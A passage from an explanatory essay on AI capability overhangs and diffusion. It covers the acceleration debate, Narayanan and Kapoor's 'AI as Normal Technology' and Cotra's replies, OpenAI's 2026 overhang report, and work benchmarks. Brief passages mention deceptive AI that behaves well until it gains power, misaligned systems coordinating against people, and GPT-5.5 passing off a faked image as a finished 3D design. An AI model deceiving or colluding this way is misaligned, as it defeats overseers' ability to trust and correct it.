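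The value of *s* depends on what developers hold back. Christiano thought that holding back techniques such as RLHF was an especially poor choice, because somebody could quickly add them later and erase most of the delay. A delay in a new generation of chips would be harder to make up, because even a company in a hurry has to wait for factories.

The same calculation can be used to compare Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of how much sooner ChatGPT made AGI arrive. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Suppose GPT-4 would have had the same effect on the public if ChatGPT hadn't been released, so that ChatGPT brought this effect forward by 15 weeks. If AGI comes only one to four weeks sooner as a result, as Christiano guessed, then 11 to 14 of the 15 weeks are regained later, and the launch breaks even when later time is worth between 1.1 and 1.4 times as much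 as present time. With Habryka's lower figure of eight weeks, seven are regained and later time has to be worth more than twice as much. With his upper figure of 16 weeks, none are regained and the launch can't break even on this measure.

Christiano thought that speeding up AI had probably gone from helpful to harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3. In his view, the overhang argument made the harm seem smaller but did not mean that developers should go faster. He also said it was fairly likely that he would later change his mind, if really useful safety work turned out to have begun only once there were more dangerous systems to study.

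### Replies to the overhang argument

Conjecture, an AI safety company, published the main reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, on 15 February 2023, about four weeks before GPT-4 came out. The reply argues that there is no clear line between removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities, because somebody who gets more out of an existing model has made AI more capable, and later developers will build on the result.

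One example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small group around the text-adventure game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. AI companies then trained models to reason this way by default, and the models became significantly more capable. Conjecture concludes that those years of obscurity slowed progress a great deal.

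Christiano's side can use the same example. Existing models already had the capability, hardly anybody knew about it, and developers adopted it quickly once they heard, as the overhang argument predicts. The example therefore supports both the claim that obscurity delayed the change and the claim that the change was more abrupt when it came. Whether the delay was worth the added abruptness depends again on *s* and *q*.

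Conjecture also argues that progress looks exponential for much of its course, so a small early advance has large consequences later. If capability doubles every year, an early improvement of 10% brings every later level forward by log₂(1.1) years, or about seven weeks. The gain in capability grows along the curve, but the gain in time stays at seven weeks. Conjecture's view implies that later progress doesn't slow to offset any of this head start, so *s* is zero and the whole top row of the table applies. In Christiano's view, slower progress later offsets some of it, because easy improvements run out and other inputs to progress don't arrive any sooner.

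A commenter from AI Impacts described an attempt to find out which of two patterns fits history better. In the first, technologies follow an underlying trend, so an unusually large advance today is little evidence of the level they will reach later. In the second, advances arrive at random and add up, so each large one brings the goal closer. The group's data on AI and other technologies seemed to show that a large advance did not change the later percentage rate of progress, which favours the second pattern and a low *s*.

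That result is very weak evidence. The commenter called the work "super preliminary" and said it was unpublished, used a small and probably incomplete dataset, and lacked rigorous statistics. The group had also looked at data in which progress was not slowing down, so it could easily have missed the slowdown that Christiano had in mind. The commenter's best guess was still that faster progress now leads to slower progress later.

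Conjecture's point about incentives is more persuasive. Companies gain money and prestige from improving AI, so people will find arguments for doing it more readily than arguments against. One group can also act alone and impose the risk on everybody. If each researcher excuses a small acceleration because others would soon have done the same, the accelerations add up. Christiano's calculation might be right for one technique and still be a bad rule for a whole industry, particularly when the people choosing values for *s* and *q* profit from a favourable answer.

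### Six kinds of trigger

ChatGPT's trigger was a new interface, but other events can also bring existing capability into wide use.

| Trigger | Dated example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| New interface | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022: a million users in five days | The developer, and any outsider whom its rules allow to build one |
| Price cut | OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, 1 March 2023: a tenth of the price of the previous GPT-3.5 model | The developer, under pressure from rivals and falling costs |
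| Open-weight release | DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025: first place in Apple's US chart of free apps a week later | The developer before publication, and nobody afterwards |
| Better tools around an unchanged model | SWE-agent, spring 2024: from 1.3% to 12.5% of a set of programming problems | Anybody with access to the model |
| Legal change | Italy, 31 March to 28 April 2023: ChatGPT unavailable for four weeks, then restored | Governments and courts |
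| Competitor's move | Image generators, 2022: OpenAI revived its shelved chatbot within months | The competitor |

One event can combine several triggers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 already offered similar capability, so R1 mainly widened access to it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, and DeepSeek also offered a free app. On 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value as investors reconsidered how much computing power AI would need. Because the weights, the low price and the app arrived at about the same time, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

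Better tools are the hardest trigger to predict because the model doesn't change. SWE-agent, built at Princeton University, gives a language model commands for searching, editing and testing code. On SWE-bench, a collection of real faults and requests from software projects, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the problems when it was given the relevant files and 12.5% when it used SWE-agent. Someone who tested the model only the first way would have measured about a tenth of the success rate it could reach with better tools.

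Coding agents, which write and test software over many steps, then became a large business. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, for general use in May 2025. The company said that annualised revenue from it reached $1 billion by November and passed $2.5 billion in February 2026. But Anthropic also released stronger models during those months, so the revenue reflects both new capability and existing capability coming into use. *Scale, schlep, and systems* makes a similar division for the period around ChatGPT, crediting most of the progress to scale, meaning larger models with more data and computing power, and part of it to "schlep", the tedious work of turning models into usable systems. If schlep has to be done again for every use, better tools will bring existing capability into use in many small steps. A general-purpose coding agent may speed this up by doing some of the schlep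 itself.

A good example of a legal change is harder to find. Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users, and the service returned four weeks later. This shows that a government can turn access off and on for a whole country, but four weeks is too short for much unused capability to build up. A bigger test would be a law that suddenly allowed AI to prescribe medicines or sign legal documents years after it became able to do so competently.

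Competitors can prompt a developer to release a capability it had set aside. According to the Forbes account, OpenAI brought back its chatbot partly because the alternatives it preferred had not caught on internally and partly because tools such as Stable Diffusion had set off a surge of activity in AI. Ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft was already building the technology into Bing and Office, so neither company controlled the overall sequence of releases, even though each controlled its own.

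A developer that hosts its own model decides the price, the interface and who gets access, and it can forbid or block outside tools it considers dangerous. Governments decide what the law permits and can require notice or testing before a release in their jurisdiction, but they have little influence over a foreign company that publishes its model's weights.

Even full control over a release does not help much if the developer fails to recognise what will trigger widespread use. Fast Company Middle East reports that OpenAI decided everything about ChatGPT's launch after watching developers enjoy conversations with the model on the API's test page. Its employees' highest guess for the number of users in the first week was still ten times too low. A developer in that position can limit the number of users at first and raise the limit in steps. It doesn't need to forecast demand to do this, but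 it must be willing to turn customers away.

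## AI as Normal Technology: the case that slow diffusion protects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think ChatGPT's early growth is a poor guide to how fast AI will change the world, because people can open an app long before their employers reorganise around it. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that slow diffusion gives society time and many opportunities to act. In 2026 they clarified that this argument concerns jobs and the economy. Attackers can use AI before organisations adopt it, so the danger from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

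### Separate speed limits

The first speed limit Narayanan and Kapoor describe is on invention. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but invention may be slower than that growth suggests. Researchers concentrate on popular ideas, and a study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. Little in the essay depends on this limit, because they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if invention becomes arbitrarily fast.

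Innovation, which turns methods into products, is slow when mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of road testing only as far as safety allowed. Organisations also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so AI may have to learn complex work separately in each of them.

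Diffusion is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

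Some of these barriers can fall quickly, though, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence shows. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. GPT-5 then began choosing the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The unused capability was an overhang, and the new interface triggered its release. A hospital can't close its adoption gap so easily, because it has to retrain its staff and satisfy a regulator.

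"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that diffusion will be slowest where errors are most serious. Its authors and their colleagues had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind modern language models. The essay attributes this largely to safety. Developers find it hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every setting, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration demand evidence.

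However, rules do not always come before adoption. The essay cites the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market fall in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, as an example of good regulation because new curbs on trading followed. But traders had adopted automated systems before those curbs existed.

### Many points at which to act

If AI's effects depend on diffusion, its benefits and risks arise mainly when someone deploys it, and several parties can intervene before harm occurs. A company can give an AI system access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, and shut it down automatically if it exceeds a limit. A buyer can test it and monitor its use, and a regulator can withhold permission. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures can keep AI under control without perfect alignment or human approval of every action.

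"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that markets will help, because customers won't pay for AI that makes too many errors. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was the most cautious and did well, while Uber sold its unit and Cruise lost its licence and prepared to close. The paper gives social media as a counterexample. Its harms are hard to trace to a particular product decision, so companies suffered less for neglecting safety and regulators acted slowly. The argument is therefore strongest for AI that fails visibly and whose owner bears the consequences.

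### Epic's sepsis model

Caution can catch failures that a developer's own tests miss. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a model to alert doctors to patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model seemed highly accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in old records this input was a strong clue that a patient had it. But an alert is useful only before the doctor has recognised the sepsis, and at that point there is no prescription for the model to use.

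Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis and 80 of them eventually receive antibiotics. A model that flags everyone on antibiotics would find 80 of the 100 cases in the old records, but on the ward it would find none before the doctor did. More testing on the same records would not expose the mistake, because the records show who received antibiotics. A hospital could expose it by running the model on current patients without showing doctors the alerts, then checking whether the alerts came before the doctors' decisions.

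The case supports careful deployment, but it doesn't show that slow diffusion protected patients. The 2021 study that the essay cites for the failure calls the model "widely implemented" in its title. Hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers found the problem, and news of Epic's overhaul came only in 2022. Delay would have helped if someone had used the time to test the model under real conditions. The example also suggests that a model can spread quickly, even in medicine, when it comes from a hospital's existing software supplier.

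### Wide access and cautious use

"AI as Normal Technology" mainly recommends resilience, which means making shocks less likely to cause harm and limiting the harm they do cause. In phishing, for example, an attacker's email tricks an employee into revealing a password. A marketer and a thief can ask a language model for the same persuasive email, so training the model to refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

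Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to have powerful AI too. Google, for instance, added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed software unexpected inputs to find faults. They also favour competition and open-weight releases, partly because products that rely on the same model share its weaknesses. Similarly, worms spread in the 2000s through Windows computers that had the same weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to encourage adoption through training, open data and clearer liability rules.

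"AI as Normal Technology" forecasts slow diffusion but doesn't recommend it for its own sake. It favours a small gap between the models labs use internally and those they release, so that defenders and researchers can use the best ones. It predicts that the adoption gap will remain large where organisations have good reason to be careful.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls the opposite policy nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models. The paper describes this policy as brittle because the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits. A leak or theft could then give attackers a strong model while defenders had little experience with weaker ones. Narayanan compares that experience to an immune system, as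 in the inoculation argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the adoption gap gives people time, but they also think that capability held back by restriction can do more damage when the restriction fails, which is a form of the overhang argument. They acknowledge that part of their approach, promoting open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend such measures cautiously and want policymakers to be ready to change course. Other resilience measures, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, would be useful whether or not superintelligent AI is a real prospect.

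### AI research inside a company

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in Asterisk magazine in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discussed whether an AI company could escape these limits. Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, feared that companies would use AI almost exclusively to speed up research towards superintelligence. They would sell just enough products to keep investors interested and wouldn't bother to perfect a personal assistant that would be much easier to build later. The rest of the world would then see little change for a while, and a great deal within a few years.

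Several of the essay's barriers are weaker inside such a company. No regulator has to approve each use of an AI research assistant, and a failed experiment usually wastes computing time rather than endangering a patient. The people who would adopt the tool also build it. But some research has no simple test of success, and experiments still need computing power.

Narayanan replied that much of AI's learning has to happen through deployment, so a company couldn't complete it alone. He also predicted that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". This prediction is convincing for hospitals and law firms, which would still have to change how they worked, but it doesn't settle what the company itself, or somebody who stole its model, could do.

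Cotra explained the disagreement as one between a universal quantifier (every case) and an existential quantifier (at least one case). Narayanan was considering how long AI would take to reach every job, including those with the most cautious employers, whereas Cotra was worried about the first place where AI could have explosive consequences, particularly through harmful uses that regulation would not slow.

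Somebody can start using a new capability almost immediately even if average adoption is slow. If 1,000 groups each have a 1% chance every month of starting to use it, about 69 months will pass before half of them do, but the chance that at least one starts in the first month is more than 99.99%.

Cotra also doubted that society could always rely on some AI systems to keep others in check, because powerful misaligned systems might coordinate against people. Narayanan agreed that he was assuming defenders could keep up if they practised on weaker systems, and that clear warning signs would appear if he was wrong. He said that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't measured the right things.

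His later statements leave more room for Cotra's scenario. The September 2025 guide concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems speed up their own development by automating AI research. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everybody out of work.

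Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will look for early signs of recursive self-improvement. In its founders' first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written. This result supports Narayanan's doubts about open-ended research, but applies only to the agents tested.

### What would change their minds

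Narayanan was unusually specific about what would count against him. Cotra proposed all the tests below except the one on cybersecurity.

| Observation | Narayanan's response |
|---|---|
| AI trained largely on games and simulations does well at open-ended tasks | Strong evidence against his speed limit |
| An agent reliably shops or plans a wedding, but is too slow and expensive to sell | "Super convincing", because he expects costs to fall |
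| A general personal assistant works without special setup in 2025 or 2026 | A big shift in his view of how quickly AI will affect the world |
| Company records show AI leading teams and controlling significant money | A substantial change in much of what he thinks |
| Better AI shifts the cybersecurity balance towards attackers | A reason to consider where to slow development |
| A trial shows that AI can guide random high-school students through making smallpox | Some version of a pause, if it would keep the capability from attackers |

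Narayanan supported a pause only if the evidence was compelling and open-weight models were well behind the best private ones, since attackers could otherwise carry on without the companies' help. He hoped that regular testing would give earlier warning, and he preferred screening DNA orders and checking buyers' identities.

Cotra mostly named observations that would distinguish their views, without saying which result would make her abandon hers. She did say she would be reassured if AI needed huge amounts of data for each job, because its harms would then appear in smaller forms first and people could practise against them. If skills AI learned inside a company transferred easily to the outside world, people might get no such practice. She thought it plausible that development would end up close to this case.

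None of these tests has a numerical threshold, so Cotra and Narayanan could still disagree about whether an assistant was reliable enough to count. Both wanted more information from AI companies, and Narayanan saw transparency as a much lighter restriction than stopping open-weight releases.

### The 2026 clarification

The September 2025 guide had already described the economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so a reader could accept one and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson largely did so in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed that AI's effects on jobs had so far been slow but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

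Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 with a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They wrote that their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, while the risk of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more (the offense-defense balance). An attacker, they wrote, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

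The distinction is easy to lose. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview Mounk published the same year, Narayanan again described bottlenecks that delay AI's effects, "both good and bad", by decades. He added that this applies especially to integrating AI into the economy, which is where the original argument is strongest.

Slow adoption can make misuse more dangerous, because defenders need to adopt new tools too. A long adoption gap gives them time only if attackers are also slow to adopt AI. A hospital that takes years to introduce an AI scheduling tool may also take years to introduce AI-assisted security. The May 2026 essay lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the organisations at real risk.

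For cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on an encouraging precedent. For years, automated tools have found software vulnerabilities on a scale that people cannot match. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. They admit that the transition was painful, because attackers had the advantage for a time and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also say that AI might upset the balance again.

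There is no consensus on whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Narayanan told Cotra that he wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the Cyber Grand Challenge that the US defence research agency DARPA completed in 2016.

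Biological attacks face different bottlenecks from those that slow a law firm's adoption of AI. An attacker has to buy materials, get access to equipment and master practical techniques that are hard to learn from text. Governments can tighten control over materials and equipment. This protection doesn't depend on slow AI adoption, and it would weaken if suppliers stopped checking their customers.

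### How much of the safety claim remains

The claim is still strong for accidents in well-regulated industries. Airlines and hospitals can test a system before giving it more responsibility, as long as they look for the kind of error that Epic missed. The claim is also strong for job losses, because workers and governments should have years to respond to changes that depend on reorganising whole companies. Slow diffusion provides almost no protection against misuse, so that protection has to come from defenders or physical obstacles.

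Misaligned AI is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI which misunderstands its instructions would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But a deceptive system might behave well until it had more power. They consider deception an engineering problem that researchers can address with better tests and AI tools that detect it. If they are wrong, cautious adoption could create false confidence, since the system would pass each test as it gained responsibility.

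Organisations may not be that cautious. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, points out that the US armed forces already use AI widely and that the Pentagon sought access to Anthropic's leading model for "all lawful purposes". Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly excluded military AI from their analysis, so these examples don't refute their essay, but the protection they describe doesn't cover some of the most consequential uses of AI. The critique allows that their policy of resilience may be right even if their view of AI is wrong.

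"AI as Normal Technology" also predicted that people would stay in control because AI would not be much better than trained humans at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 experiment in which AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did is a reason not to rely on this prediction. It doesn't clearly refute the prediction, because people often choose to give to charity and may not be acting against their own interests when they do. A better test would be whether AI is much better than trained humans at persuading employees to hand over passwords.

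### Why governments underinvest in resilience

The May 2026 essay calls a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on releasing certain models could meet all three criteria. Kapoor and Narayanan compare such a ban with nuclear nonproliferation, which required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is difficult to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restriction would delay the spread of a capability by months at most.

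Yet governments find restriction easier. A president can impose some of it alone, and the burden falls on companies that many people blame for the risk. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations to repair their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at this because decades of added procedures and veto points have made it less able to act. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures with broad support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

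If governments are as ineffective as the essay suggests, they could waste many of the years that slow diffusion provides, which weakens the essay's case. Narayanan told Cotra that the urgency of AI might end policymakers' complacency about pandemics, but that could require a frightening demonstration.

A short restriction could also help resilience if defenders used the time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that good testing of models before release could give defenders longer to prepare, and Kapoor and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that slowing change "can buy valuable time", though they still called resilience the most neglected defence. Some of the work can start before national governments act. RAND, a research organisation, argues that individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and local authorities can all contribute, using earlier civil defence and preparations for terrorism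 as models.

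## OpenAI's 2026 overhang report: measuring capability that is not used

Both sides of the argument about delay need to know how much AI capability is unused. If there is very little, its sudden use can't do much damage, and slow adoption isn't delaying much of AI's impact either. OpenAI tried to measure this in January 2026 by comparing heavy users of ChatGPT with typical ones. Other researchers have compared what AI could do with what people use it for, or have given AI whole projects to complete. The results differ widely, mainly because the researchers count different things as capability.

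### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the difference between what AI tools can do and what a typical person uses them for. To estimate it, the company counted reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working out an answer. A model will usually produce far more of these when asked to find an error in a list of 5,000 payments than when asked to write a birthday message, so OpenAI treats the number of tokens as a sign of how deeply someone uses ChatGPT.

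OpenAI limited these comparisons to subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan, who all have the same access to reasoning models and tools.

| Comparison | Reasoning tokens per user | Reasoning tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Power user (95th percentile) and typical user (median) | 7 times as many | Almost 3 times as many |
| Average OpenAI employee and typical Plus user | 15 times as many | More than 5 times as many |
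| Leading and lagging countries | 3 times as many | Not given |

Power users ask harder questions and also ask more often. A person's total tokens are their number of messages multiplied by their tokens per message, so these figures imply that power users send a little over twice as many messages (7 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3). This estimate is rough because the user at the 95th percentile for total tokens may not be at the 95th percentile for tokens per message.

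The differences between countries don't simply follow income. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that this is likely because $20 is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people who pay it there may be unusually keen users. Countries also differ more in demanding uses than in simple ones. Users in Singapore sent over three times as many coding messages as the average user in a typical country, but leading countries were only 46% ahead in looking up information and creating media.

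OpenAI also found that 19% of monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, its paid product for large organisations, had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

### Effort, value and the missing ceiling

Reasoning tokens measure effort, but three days before the report came out, OpenAI had defined the overhang by the value that people get from AI, which a token count can't measure. A lawyer may get more value from one well-chosen question than a colleague gets from an hour of confused ones, even though the colleague uses more tokens. If a new model needs half as many tokens to reach the same answer, its users will seem to be using AI less deeply.

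To connect effort with value, OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 organisations, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits those features would probably both use them and save time. The heise online article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI's figures don't establish any effect on a company's or country's productivity.

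The measure also compares users only with each other. If every subscriber doubled their use, the ratio between the power user and the typical user would still be seven. If power users switched to simple tasks, the ratio would fall and the overhang would seem to shrink, even though nobody was using more of the model's capability. OpenAI concedes that the measure is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture the limit of what the tools can do.

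OpenAI considers its estimates conservative because they leave out its most advanced subscribers and capabilities available only through the API. But the estimates could be too high, because a typical subscriber may have no harder work to give the model. For example, heise online points out that some of the 19% who had never used data analysis may have no data to analyse.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion too. The report promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers OpenAI's services to governments. The programme's head, the former British chancellor George Osborne, warned in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that some countries could fall behind in ways that will be difficult to reverse. A government that accepts this warning has a reason to buy from OpenAI. The token counts may still be right, but outsiders can't check them, and the claim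 that countries need more AI depends on much more than those counts.

### Unused capability or an unsuitable product

In *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that OpenAI's talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit, meaning that it doesn't meet a need strongly enough for people to keep using it. ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but only 5% of its users paid, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025.

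Evans infers that most people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most. The message count doesn't show this, because somebody who sends two messages every day would also stay under 1,000 a year. But people who send ChatGPT so few messages are unlikely to be giving it much of their work.

A better model might not change that. Evans suggests people may not know what to type into an empty box, or that a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, puts more of the responsibility on users. According to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), he thinks employees give AI tasks that are too small, such as a simple search, or too big, such as solving a billion-dollar problem.

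Training would bring unused capability into use fairly gradually if Chatterji is right, but if Evans is right, a better product could do it much faster, as ChatGPT did with GPT-3.5. Evans's objection is compatible with a large overhang, because he expects much of AI's value to come from products that nobody has invented yet. The overhang would be negligible only if most people had no use for the harder capabilities in any form.

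Organisations' use of AI is also widespread but shallow. An opinion piece in The National cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which 88% of the organisations surveyed had used AI in at least one business function the year before. Use of AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, was still below 10% in almost every function. The article also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis finding that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours by August 2025.

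### Comparing possible tasks with observed ones

Unlike OpenAI's token count, Anthropic's measure compares use with an estimate of what AI could do. Anthropic starts with ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 for the tasks in American occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic then checks which of these tasks people use Claude for at work. It gives full weight to automated use and half weight to use alongside a person, and accounts for how much time workers spend on each task.

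This method produced the 94% and 33% figures for computer and mathematical jobs. Computer programmers had the highest observed coverage of any occupation, at 75%. Across all occupations, 30% of workers had no coverage because their tasks hardly appeared in Anthropic's data.

The ratings don't show how quickly anyone could close the gap. Eloundou and colleagues gave the highest score to authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do this. Anthropic lists legal limits, software requirements and human checking among the general reasons people may not use AI for a task it could speed up. A pharmacy might have to deal with all three before it could use AI to authorise refills.

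Anthropic's comparison could overstate or understate the gap. The ratings are from early 2023, so they leave out what later models can do. The half weight makes observed use look smaller, because people who always worked alongside Claude and never automated anything could use it for 66% of their work and still score 33%. Observed use can also look too large, because a task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most workers in that occupation still do it by hand.

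A fixed list of tasks also leaves out new kinds of work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found demand for new combinations of skills, as well as larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

Actual use still seems to be a better guide to impact than theoretical capability. For each additional 10 percentage points of observed coverage in an occupation, official projections of job growth to 2034 are 0.6 points lower. Anthropic found no such relationship when it used the theoretical ratings alone. These are projections, and the impact so far has been small. Unemployment hasn't clearly risen among the most exposed workers. People aged 22 to 25 are about 14% less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations than they were in 2022, but this result is barely statistically significant.

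### Expert tasks and whole projects

A model may speed up a task without doing it well enough for an employer to rely on the result. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark measures the quality of models' work on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 completed about 70% of them to the standard of industry experts.

The same model completed only 2.5% of the projects in the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from real freelance work. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the work of a paid professional. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects cover areas such as animation, architecture and data analysis, and half took the professional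 more than 11.5 hours.

Long projects give a model more opportunities to fail. An architect's client, for example, needs the floor plan, the 3D model and the pictures all to show the same house. Scale Labs examined early failures and found poor-quality work in 46% of them and incomplete work, such as a video that was cut short, in 36%. A project could have several faults.

Even these projects are simpler than a job. The index excludes work that requires talking with clients, and *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks in both benchmarks as well defined and relatively self-contained. The paper therefore concludes that a high score wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole digital profession.

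Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly from a low base. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later scores of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (about 38 of the 240 projects) for Anthropic's Fable 5. An earlier score for Fable 5, which The Decoder reported as 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before testing finished.

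Some of this rise comes from a better setup. The original agents had up to $30 of computing for each project, while the newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The newer tests also added a second agent that criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results, so the earlier tests probably missed some existing capability.

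A capability can also cost too much to use. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), not including the cost of paying someone to pick out the good ones. Professionals had done half the projects in the index for $200 or less each. Most attempts don't use the full budget, so the real cost would be lower, but a client could still reasonably decide not to use this capability yet.

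Checking the work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human reviewers' overall acceptance rate on earlier models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom, and a reviewer had to open the 3D file to notice that the model was malformed. An estimate of unused capability that relied on AI judges could therefore be almost three times too high.

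Partial success creates a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested models on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But when Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A chart with the right data and the wrong labels might earn most of the marks, but an employee would have to correct it before Epoch could publish it.

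### One model under two setups

The way testers set up a model can change its score as much as a new model would. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these puzzles with the standard setup and 99.9% with another.

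Both tests used the same model. The standard test's software removes the model's internal reasoning after every move, which makes it easier to compare different companies' models fairly. The other setup keeps the reasoning, so Astra has a record of what it has tried and why. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement uses the 99.9% figure.

The 62.7% figure is better for comparing companies, while 99.9% is a better measure of what Astra can do when somebody sets it up competently. Whether the 37-point difference is unused capability depends on people's software. Those whose software already keeps the model's reasoning can use that capability now, and a software update could make it available to others without new training. These puzzles have fixed rules and clear goals, though, so a similar change might help much less with a freelance project.

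### More code but few more releases

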